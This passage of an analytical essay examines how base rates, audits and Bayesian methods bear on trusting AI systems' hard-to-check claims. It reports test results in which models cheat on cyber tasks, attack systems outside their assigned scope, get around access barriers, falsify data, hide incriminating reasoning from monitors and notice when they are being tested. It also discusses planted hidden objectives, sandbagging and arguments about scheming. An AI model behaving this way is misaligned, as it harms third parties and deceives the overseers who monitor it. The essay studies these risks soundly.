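To avoid this, human experts need to mark a random sample of the same proofs, so that the auditor can measure the tool's error rates on them. A good tool reduces the number of expert checks needed but can't eliminate them. Repeating a machine's check doesn't solve the problem either, because it can miss the same kind of error every time. Liu describes a case from number theory in which twelve rounds of checking with three AI systems found nothing wrong with a draft proof, but OSVerify then found an error.

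### Comparing AlphaFold with crystals

AlphaFold gives a confidence score to each residue, or amino acid unit, in the protein structures it predicts. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and 70 or more means moderate to high. Scores like these let an auditor sort the claims into classes, each of which can have its own base rate. Someone relying on the prediction for a residue with a score of 95 needs to know how often predictions with such scores are right, which may be very different from the average for all residues.

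*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares predictions with 102 electron density maps, which show where the electrons are in a protein crystal. The researchers computed the maps from X-ray data without using the structures that other scientists had deposited in the public database. If part of a prediction disagreed with both the map and the deposited structure, that part was probably wrong about the molecule in the crystal. They conclude that AlphaFold's predictions speed up experimental work but don't replace it.

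However, the 102 proteins may make AlphaFold look more accurate than it is. The procedure that produced the maps started from AlphaFold predictions, and the researchers kept only the cases in which the final model fitted the data well. Proteins with badly wrong initial predictions are therefore more likely to have been excluded.

The selection in another test works in the opposite direction. Crystallographers can often interpret their X-ray data by starting from a model already close to the real structure, a technique called molecular replacement. It typically works if the model is off by less than 1.5 ångströms on average, and it may work if half the atoms are within 2 ångströms. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions were good enough for 208 of 215 recent structures, or 97%. Automated refinement then produced a high-quality model in 87% of cases.

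The scientists who first solved these 215 structures used a different method, probably because molecular replacement had failed with the models they had. According to *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, the study used these structures for that reason, to recreate the situation of someone facing a difficult new protein. AlphaFold might do better on an ordinary sample. But 97% is the share of predictions that were a good enough starting point, and a prediction can pass this test with many of its atoms in the wrong place.

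Both tests leave out proteins that nobody has managed to crystallise. If flexible proteins are harder both to crystallise and to predict, AlphaFold's accuracy on the proteins people can check will be higher than its accuracy on the rest.

### Hiding the answers

Researchers can also use questions they know the answers to as stand-ins for questions they can't check. They train a system on easy questions, then see how many hard ones it gets right when the answers to those have been kept out of its training.

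*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an experiment that grouped the questions in several benchmarks by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training on easy questions had limited benefit for hard ones, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On one benchmark, training on any group hardly improved scores on the others. On another, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones, so success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones either.

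*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from on-policy distillation, in which one model practises on questions while a "teacher" model gives feedback on its answers. Some models practised on grade-school word problems, and others on mathematics problems rated above 8 on a 1-to-9 difficulty scale. Both groups improved substantially, and their final average scores differed by less than two points.

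The two results don't necessarily conflict. A teacher that is good at hard problems may pass on some of that ability whatever questions the other model practises on, and models with similar average accuracy can still differ on the hardest questions. But together the results suggest that no single adjustment will convert accuracy on easy questions into accuracy on hard ones. The drop in accuracy depends on how developers trained the system and on how far the hard questions are from the easy ones.

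A third experiment, First Proof, used problems from current research. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas that they had already proved and challenged AI developers to prove them too. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. Experts judged about five of the OpenAI model's ten proofs correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Ten questions are too few to estimate a base rate precisely. If exactly five of the OpenAI model's proofs are correct, the confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%.

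All these experiments share a limitation that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states in general terms. Nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. The experimenters know the answers they hide, and the questions that people most want to ask may differ in important ways from every question with a known answer. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe would go wrong on questions where people are fooled, which aren't necessarily the difficult ones. It could do well on hard mathematics and still give false answers about a vault whose camera a thief had tampered with.

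### Does a known base rate make success superfluous?

Magnus and Callender argued that if anyone could find out what share of theories is true, the no-miracles argument would be superfluous. This half of their dilemma is much weaker for AI claims that can be checked, even if checking them takes a lot of work. An auditor who checks 400 of 10,000 claims learns roughly how many of the other 9,600 are true without checking any of them.

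An auditor who knows what share of the claims are true still doesn't know which ones are, but further tests can help. About 31.5% of the answers that passed Aletheia's own check were technically correct. If an auditor ran 1,000 such answers through a tool with OSVerify's error rates on research-level proofs, the tool would pass 299 of the 315 correct answers and 288 of the 685 incorrect ones. An answer that passed would have a 51% chance of being correct, and one that failed would have a 4% chance. The auditor needs the base rate to calculate these chances, so knowing it makes the further test more useful.

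Magnus and Callender would be right, though, that a record of success adds little once the base rate is known. If a random sample has shown that 90% of a system's hard-to-check claims are true, people who believe the remaining claims are relying mostly on the audit, not on the system's long record on easy questions. This would disappoint a realist, who wants success itself to be the reason for believing a theory, but it needn't bother someone who only wants to know whether to trust the system's answers.

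Interpreting an audit, like any record of successes, requires a prior, but a large sample outweighs the prior, as a long test does. Because the auditor chooses at random from the claims people care about, the unchecked claims can differ from the sample only by chance.

The dilemma still applies fully to claims that nobody will ever be able to check. Suppose a system says that a country would have avoided a recession if its central bank had cut interest rates a year earlier. Economists can argue about this, but they can't rerun the year. If no claim in a class can be checked, the checked share *c* is zero and the inequality allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%. To learn what share of those claims are true, people would need another way to tell which are true, and then they wouldn't need to infer the share from the system's success elsewhere.

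Many classes of claims include some that auditors can check and some that they can't. If auditors could in principle check 80% of a system's claims, and a large random sample shows that 90% of those are true, then overall accuracy is between about 72% and 92%. Further sampling won't narrow that range, because the other 20% can't be checked. It may also be hard to tell which claims can be checked, because the most thorough check available can share the weakness of a simpler one. For example, a second expert who watches the same video of the vault will make the same mistake as the first. An auditor can settle that case by opening the vault and looking for the diamond, but has no equivalent check for a medical diagnosis that every doctor finds plausible and no later test or symptom could contradict.

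## Can other AI systems, or theory about training, supply the base rate?

An auditor can't sample claims that nobody can check, so a base rate for those claims would have to come from somewhere else. It could come from how other AI systems turned out, or from reasoning about how developers train such systems. Either source would give a prior that doesn't depend on the new system's own successes.

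### One system, many groups

Every AI system belongs to many groups. A new coding assistant may be a language model, the successor to last year's assistant, a product of one particular company and a system that learned from human ratings. If the share of reliable systems differs between these groups, each gives a different prior. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference-class problem. John Venn's nineteenth-century example was a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. His estimated chance of living to 61 is much lower if it is based on the records of people with tuberculosis than if it is based on the records of fifty-year-old Englishmen.

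Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main accounts of probability face this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about a system her belief should depend on. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On his view, a system has one probability of being reliable given that it belongs to a certain group, and another given that it belongs to a different group, but no probability apart from any group.

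The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which we have reliable statistics. For AI systems, a narrow group and reliable statistics are hard to get together, as these invented figures show:

| Group the new system belongs to | Systems examined | Reliable systems | 95% confidence interval for the share that is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language models | 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
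| Models from the same developer | 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| Models from the same developer, trained by the same method | 2 | 1 | 9% to 91% |

The two models in the bottom row are most like the new one, but two cases are almost no evidence about a base rate. The 100 models in the top row give a fairly precise estimate, but for a group that the new system may not resemble.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem is less serious for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, because statistical methods can then keep the errors small across many groups. But these methods can't settle the probability for any one individual. This makes the result more useful for judging claims than for judging systems. A single forecasting system may make a million predictions, which an auditor can sort by subject, time span and stated confidence. Only a few companies build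 the most capable AI systems, however, and they release too few for the same approach to work.

### When is a new model a random pick?

Dawid and Hartmann treated a new theory as a random pick from its field, and Boge objected with his example of the untested weather forecaster. For AI models, we can say more exactly when the assumption is reasonable. It is reasonable when the models are what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their names would not change what we expect of each.

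Suppose a developer trains 50 models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random numbers that training starts from, and then tests 49 of them thoroughly. Nothing we know distinguishes the fiftieth from the rest, so the share of reliable models among the 49 is a good prior for it. But when a developer releases a new generation of models, we know that it changed the data, the training methods or the amount of computing power, and probably tried to fix whatever went wrong last time. Nyström thought that anyone who calls a new theory atypical of its field should say why. We can easily say why a new AI model is atypical, but it is much harder to say whether the changes made it more reliable or less.

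On some measures, results from models already tested predict the next model's result well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. The average rate of any four models predicts the fifth model's rate to within 4 percentage points.

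Another AISI test had much less uniform results. In September 2026 the institute reported how often three OpenAI models attacked software outside the scope of a simulated security test without being asked to. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The two older models averaged about 3%, which would have been a poor prediction for Astra.

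These rates apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI tested Astra before its public release and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block such activity. The test ran in a simulation, so the model touched no live systems. The model often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on a real network.

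The instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month, reports a lower rate for AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The rate fell to 2 of 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. This thirtyfold difference is larger than the difference between Astra and Sol. A base rate for "GPT-6 Astra" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what instructions and tools the model had.

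Several other tests in the system card rank Sol and Astra the other way round. One gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Another placed them in office work where they met a barrier, such as a denied request for access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether they would falsify data in a simulated research task:

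| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack outside the scope of the test (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a barrier (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |

The results are compatible, because each test gives the models a different opportunity to misbehave. But someone who had seen only the bottom three rows would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in the top one too. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, which may explain some of the improvement. It also warns that a zero in such a test doesn't establish that Astra will respect every boundary. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples, and Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial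 evidence either way.

An average over several models can also be wrong for all of them. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with a group of models, and in 10 runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. But 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Unless that model also accounted for most of the runs, 8% is too low for Mythos 5 and too high for the others.

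Abilities can change even more abruptly than habits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to break into. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test measured skill, not whether a model's claims are true. But a prior for honesty based on older models may depend on the assumption that they lacked the skill to deceive their testers, and a newer model may have that skill.

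Earlier models can still help us form a prior, as long as we account for how much they differ. If three models attack out-of-scope targets in 0%, 6.3% and 29.2% of runs, we should expect a fourth model's rate to fall within a wide range and shouldn't put much trust in the average of 12%.

### Fewer independent cases than models

Testing more models would narrow that range, but by less than one might expect if the models resemble each other. Suppose we average a measurement over *n* models, and the measurements for any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average is then only as precise as it would be with this many independent models:

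n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5, or about two independent models. A thousand would also count as about two, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Averaging removes the errors peculiar to each model, but not those they share. Even with a correlation of 0.1, twenty models count as about seven.

Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed how 71 models on one leaderboard answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

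We can't put these rates of agreement into the formula, because it needs correlations. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula, the 20 models count as about 1.5 independent models. The correlation may exaggerate how alike the models are, because a mistake in a human rating makes all 20 models look wrong in the same direction.

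Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors tended to be, even if the models came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for anyone seeking a base rate, because people are most likely to believe the uncheckable claims of the most accurate models. The study measured how similar the models' mistakes are, not whether the models tend to be reliable or unreliable together. But similar training data could cause both, so it would be risky to treat the reliability of 20 models as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

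Shared errors also weaken the common practice of asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 98% chance of being right. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They are then both right 72% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 7.2% of the time. An answer they agree on now has a 91% chance of being right, so the risk of error is more than four times as high.

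*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions in a small exploratory test. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently. The paper says that agreement between models from different companies isn't in itself evidence that an answer is correct. That is too strong as a general rule, because in the example above, agreement raised the chance that an answer was right from 80% to 91%, even though the models shared many errors.

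A tester choosing a good second model needs to know how often both models fail together and how often they agree when they do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. Among pairs of answers where at least one is wrong, it measures the share where both are wrong in the same way. In the example with shared errors, that share is 7.2 / 28, or about 26%, compared with about 4% for independent models.

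Using an AI model to mark other models' answers introduces a related bias. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A base rate of reliable systems calculated from its marks would therefore be too high if the systems were weaker than the judge and too low if they were stronger.

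### Models with planted faults

Researchers can avoid relying on a judge's opinion by giving a model a fault themselves. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its replies, did not.

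Experiments like this measure how well auditors find a fault, much as a laboratory can check a disease test on samples it has deliberately infected. If the researchers also include sound models, they can measure how often auditors raise a false alarm. But the experiment can't show how common the fault is, because the researchers decided how many models would have it.

A small experiment leaves even the detection rate uncertain. Three successes in four attempts give a confidence interval from 30% to 95%, and all four teams examined the same model. A later auditing game, which AISI published in December 2025, evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

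Once auditors know their error rates, they can apply the epidemiologists' prevalence formula to systems in which nobody has planted anything. Suppose they flag 20% of such systems, and that their method detects 80% of faulty systems and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. The estimated share of faulty systems is:

(0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.14

Of 1,000 systems, about 143 would be faulty, and the auditors would flag 114 of them along with 86 sound ones. A flagged system would have a 57% chance of being faulty, and an unflagged one about a 4% chance. The 143 in 1,000 is a real base rate, which the auditors calculated without using the systems' record of success.

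However, the calculation assumes that auditors detect natural faults as often as planted ones. The table shows what the same 20% of flagged systems would mean if the error rates were different:

| Faulty systems flagged | Sound systems flagged | Share of systems that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 100% |
| 80% | 15% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |

There are several reasons to expect planted faults to differ from natural ones in how easy they are to find. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and auditors who practise on those will learn to look for similar ones. After testing Astra, AISI noted that fully assessing a model also requires noticing failures that no earlier model has shown (Help Net Security quotes the institute as calling this an urgent and open question). Researchers also tend to plant a fault by training the model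 further on a narrow set of examples, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. But researchers may also hide a planted fault so well that natural faults are easier to find.

The detection rate may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation with both Sol and Astra, and used an automated monitor to judge their written reasoning. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. To take invented rates, if the monitor raised no false alarms and detected 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

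OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, and it expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive actions even without written reasoning. It also found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors, mostly in tests where researchers told it to try. Those tests are also a kind of planted fault, because they show what the model can conceal on request but not how often it does so unprompted.

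There may also be too few systems to audit. If auditors flag 20 systems out of 100, the confidence interval for the share that is faulty runs from about 5% to 27%, even if the error rates are exactly right. If they flag 4 out of 20, it runs from zero to about 45%, and it is wider still if the 20 systems resemble each other.

### Counting the ways training could go wrong

A theory about training might supply a prior even if nobody had audited any system. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether training could produce a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Such a model, which he calls a schemer, is one kind of selectively reliable system, since it gives good answers wherever it expects people to check.

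Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for expecting schemers. A model could have any of a great many long-term goals, and most of them would give it a reason to appear trustworthy during training and gain power afterwards, so models with these goals would score well. A model that scores well without scheming needs a much more specific goal, such as doing what its developers reward. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that score well, and training will probably produce a schemer unless it favours non-schemers.

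Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, which says that since there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, we shouldn't be very confident that it will avoid all of them. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that pursue goals, are sophisticated enough to scheme, and are trained by standard methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Suppose a network has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs, and we show it 20 new ones. There are about a million (2²⁰) ways to label them, all compatible with perfect labels on the training photographs. Only 211 of these get at least 18 of the new photographs right. If all were equally likely, the network would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance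 of doing that well, yet networks regularly do. Training must therefore strongly favour some possibilities, and a simple count doesn't reflect this.

They also point out that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count "schemer" and "non-schemer" as one possibility each, the chance of a schemer is 50%. If we instead count 99 goals a schemer might have as separate possibilities, the chance is 99%, even though the network is the same.

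Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, not its possible behaviours. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours generally correspond to more settings than complicated ones. This explains why networks label new photographs correctly, so their success is no longer an objection to counting.

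A toy network with ten on-off switches shows what this reply achieves. Suppose that an honest behaviour requires three switches to be in particular positions. The other seven can be in any position, so 2⁷, or 128, settings produce it. Suppose also that there are 20 scheming behaviours, each of which requires eight particular positions and so has four settings:

| What we count | Honest | Scheming | Chance of a schemer |
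|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Settings, if honesty fixes three switches | 128 | 80 | 38% |
| Settings, if honesty fixes five switches | 32 | 80 | 71% |

Hubinger's method is better than counting behaviours, but its answer depends on how many switches each behaviour fixes, which nobody knows for a real network. Christiano and colleagues faced the same uncertainty about whether an honest reporter would be simpler than one that tells people what they would believe. Training also changes settings step by step from a starting point rather than choosing them at random, so it may reach some settings far more easily than others.

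Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count can't justify a high probability of scheming, but their example doesn't justify a low one either. Researchers know that training favours good labels because they can compare a network's answers with the correct ones on new photographs. An honest model and a skilful schemer would both do well on such a comparison, so good results don't show which of the two training favours. Carlsmith's looser version is harder to refute because its claim is weaker, but that claim is also too weak to justify choosing 25% over 5% or 50%.

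Boge's limit on the share of true theories in nuclear physics has a similar weakness, because it holds only if no class of models deserves more weight than the others. But his count has a firmer basis than a count of Carlsmith's schemers. Physicists have actually proposed the models Boge counts and used them to make successful predictions, while the schemers are possibilities that someone can divide into as many kinds as they like.

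In another respect, AI researchers are better off than philosophers of physics. A developer can train hundreds of small models in different ways and count how many have hidden goals, whereas nobody can rerun the history of nuclear physics to see how often scientists arrive at a true theory. But this count requires an audit that can detect goals that arise in training without anyone planting them, and researchers have mostly measured the error rates of such audits on goals they planted themselves.

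## What can be concluded when the base rate stays unknown?

If no audit, earlier model or theory about training supplies a base rate, people still have to decide whether to believe an AI system's answers. They can calculate what prior a conclusion would need and look for decisions that would be right for any prior they consider plausible.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

Bayes' theorem normally takes us from a prior to a posterior. In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good suggested using it in reverse, an approach that Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) develop in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*. We choose the posterior we want and solve for the prior, as we did to find the break-even priors for scientific theories:

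prior odds needed = posterior odds required / likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a system is reliable because it passed a test with a likelihood ratio of 20. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so her prior odds must have been 19 to 20, a probability of about 49%. Someone who thought only a quarter of such systems were reliable could not reach 95% from this test.

The table gives the break-even priors for several pieces of evidence from earlier examples. The first and last rows assume that a system is either generally reliable or reliable only where people can check:

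| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Prior needed for 50% | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of correct answers to checkable questions | 1 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| A proof passes Aletheia's own check | 3.6 | 22% | 84% | 96% |
| A positive result on the disease test | 20 | 4.8% | 49% | 83% |
| Ten correct answers to hard-to-check questions, chosen at random | 926 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

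Good's example was extrasensory perception. If a person correctly guesses 20 random digits in a row, the likelihood ratio is 10²⁰, because each guess had a 1 in 10 chance of being right by luck. Anyone whose prior odds were above 1 in 10²⁰ should then think extrasensory perception more likely than not. After only three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it.

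People can use this method without running the experiment, by imagining what results would change their minds and working out their priors from that. Good called it the device of imaginary results. If a sceptic says that ten correct answers to hard-to-check questions would make her think a system is as likely to be generally reliable as not, her prior that it is reliable must be about 0.1%. If five would be enough, her prior is about 3%.

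Some statisticians object that this is cheating, because it lets people choose whichever prior gives the posterior they want. The developer would be cheating if she adopted a prior of 49% just because it gave a posterior of 95%. But if she only learns that her conclusion requires a prior of 49%, she still has to find a reason to believe that figure.

Sometimes a break-even prior can be compared with outside evidence. Held and colleagues discuss seven trials of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. Together the trials suggest that the drugs reduced the odds of death by about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 47%. Their method implies that, to remain unconvinced, a doctor must have been 95% sure before the trials that the drugs would lower the odds of death by no more than about 12% and raise them by no more than about 14%. She can check whether other treatments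 for similar illnesses have had larger effects. A realist who calculates the break-even prior for a theory has no comparable record of which theories were true.

The calculation also requires agreement about the likelihood ratio. The figure of 10²⁰ is correct only if luck is the only alternative to extrasensory perception. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the guesser is cheating, the ratio can't be much more than a million. So two people who draw different conclusions from the same evidence may have different priors or different estimates of k, the chance of a false success. Someone who wouldn't believe in extrasensory perception after any number of correct guesses may think it impossible, or may just expect a trick.

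### Stating only part of a prior

An assessor may be willing to state one fact about her prior without describing the rest. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation in software engineering. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the method as finding, among all priors that fit what the assessor has stated, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

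Suppose she is 90% confident that a program has no faults, but won't say anything about how often it would fail if it had some. The program then handles 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing. How confident can she be that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands?

She has to consider the worst case for the other 10% of her prior, which is a program that fails slightly more often than once in 1,000 demands. Such a program would pass the test about 37% of the time. A program that failed often would almost certainly have failed by now, and one that hardly ever failed would satisfy the claim.

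In whole numbers, imagine 1,000 programs, of which 900 are fault-free and 100 narrowly miss the standard. All 900 pass the test, and so do about 37 of the others. The assessor can therefore be at least 900/937, or 96%, confident in the claim. In general, if her prior probability of no faults is θ, her confidence after *n* demands without failure that the failure rate is at most *b* is at least:

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

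The table gives this minimum after 1,000 demands for different claims and priors:

| Claim about the program | If θ = 90% | If θ = 50% | If θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails at most once in 100 demands | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| It fails at most once in 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 23% |
| It fails at most once in 10,000 | 91% | 52% | 11% |

The prior hardly matters for the modest claim in the top row, so assessors with different priors can still agree on the conclusion. The test adds almost nothing to the prior for the claim in the bottom row. Littlewood and Strigini described this limit of failure-free testing.

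The method also assumes that the program's results on different demands of the same kind are independent. If the 1,000 demands were 100 groups of ten near-copies, and the program always succeeded or failed on a whole group, the 96% would drop to about 91%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may be related. The worst prior then depends partly on whether any failures occurred one after another.

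After a single failure, the assessor's guaranteed confidence can fall to zero and stay there, however many successes follow. The failure proves that the program has a fault, so her 90% confidence that it had none no longer counts. She has said nothing about how the remaining 10% is distributed, so the worst prior still puts all of it just above the permitted failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same problem for some more detailed partial priors, where even an infinite run without failure would not be enough. To learn from a program that has failed once, an assessor must say more about how often faulty programs fail.

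### Can we do this for an AI system?

An assessor can reasonably hope that a short program has no faults, but a language model that answers thousands of difficult questions will almost certainly make some mistakes. For the model, she can instead state how likely she thinks it is that the error rate meets a demanding target. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that a system is wrong at most once in 1,000 questions of a certain kind. If it then answers 300 such questions without a mistake, she can be at least 94% confident that its error rate is no more than 1%. If she had started at 10%, that minimum would be only 63%.

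These figures, unlike the 3/n bound, are probabilities that the system meets the standard. She needs a prior to calculate them, but that prior is a single number rather than a whole distribution.

She still has to justify that number. For ordinary software, she might rely on how carefully the developers worked, or on a mathematical proof that the program does what it should. For an AI system, she would probably have to rely on audits of similar systems, which may be few and closely related. The method lets her conclude more from limited information, but she still needs a base rate.

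It also can't extend test results from checkable to uncheckable claims. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that a system is generally reliable and won't say what the other 90% consists of. In the worst case, that 90% consists entirely of systems that are reliable only where people can check, and that do at least as well on those questions as a generally reliable system. She therefore can't guarantee that the chance of general reliability is above 10%, however many checkable questions the system answers correctly. In the earlier example that chance rose from 10% to 25% only because we had given a 60% prior to systems that are often wrong even on checkable questions.

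### How sure do we need to be?

Realists usually want a successful theory to be more likely true than false, but someone who has to act on a claim may need a higher or lower probability. Suppose that acting on a true claim brings a gain G and acting on a false one causes a loss L, compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile on average when:

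p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L)

The required confidence therefore depends on how large the loss is compared with the gain. The last column gives the break-even prior for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20:

| Loss from a false claim, compared with the gain from a true one | Probability needed to act | Prior needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 9% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 50% | 4.8% |
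| 19 times as large | 95% | 49% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% | 98% |

A chemist might be in the first row if an AI system suggests a promising compound and she can test it cheaply. The suggestion will probably be wrong, but one success would make up for many failures. A doctor who relies on the same system for the dose of a dangerous drug may be in the last row.

The unknown base rate matters only when it could change the decision. Suppose people disagree about where the prior lies between 5% and 50%. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the posterior is between 51% and 95%. They can all agree to act on the claim if a probability of 30% is enough, and not to act if they need 99%. They have to settle their disagreement only if the threshold is between 51% and 95%.

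They may also be able to check the claim first. A check that always gives the right answer is better than acting immediately if it costs less than (1 − p) × L. Suppose a mistake would cost $100,000 and everyone agrees that the claim is at most 95% likely to be true. Such a check is then worth paying for if it costs less than $5,000, and the sceptics will think it worth even more.

### Using a weak test to decide where to look

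Magnus and Callender imagined quarantining people for a rare disease, with 50 healthy people confined for each one who was ill. A 2% chance of illness can be enough to justify this if releasing one infected person would do more harm than confining 50 healthy people.

Screening works in a similar way for an AI system's claims. Suppose a cheap automatic check flags 90% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones. Here is what happens with 10,000 claims, depending on how many are wrong:

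| Wrong claims, in 10,000 | Claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are wrong | Share of unflagged claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 509 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 585 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 67% | 1.2% |

In the middle row, most of the flags are false alarms. But experts who check the 585 flagged claims will find 90 of the 100 mistakes, whereas 585 claims chosen at random would contain about six.

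In every row, a flagged claim is much more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one. The experts can therefore decide which claims to check first without knowing the base rate, as long as the test flags wrong claims more often than right ones. But they need the base rate to decide when to stop checking, because the share of unflagged claims that are wrong is about 100 times as high in the bottom row as in the top one.

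Screening is less useful for claims that nobody can check. A doctor can follow a quick test with a more accurate one, but a person warned about an uncheckable claim can only decide whether to ignore the claim. A quick screen may also miss the mistakes that matter most. For example, a screen that compares answers with human judgement won't flag the mistakes of a human simulator, which gives the answers a human would think are correct.

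### Do developers state a prior?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and AI developers have started to adopt them. Concluding that a model is "acceptably safe" involves both a posterior probability and a view of how much risk is tolerable, so we might expect a safety case to include some information about the prior.

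On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any company continues training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

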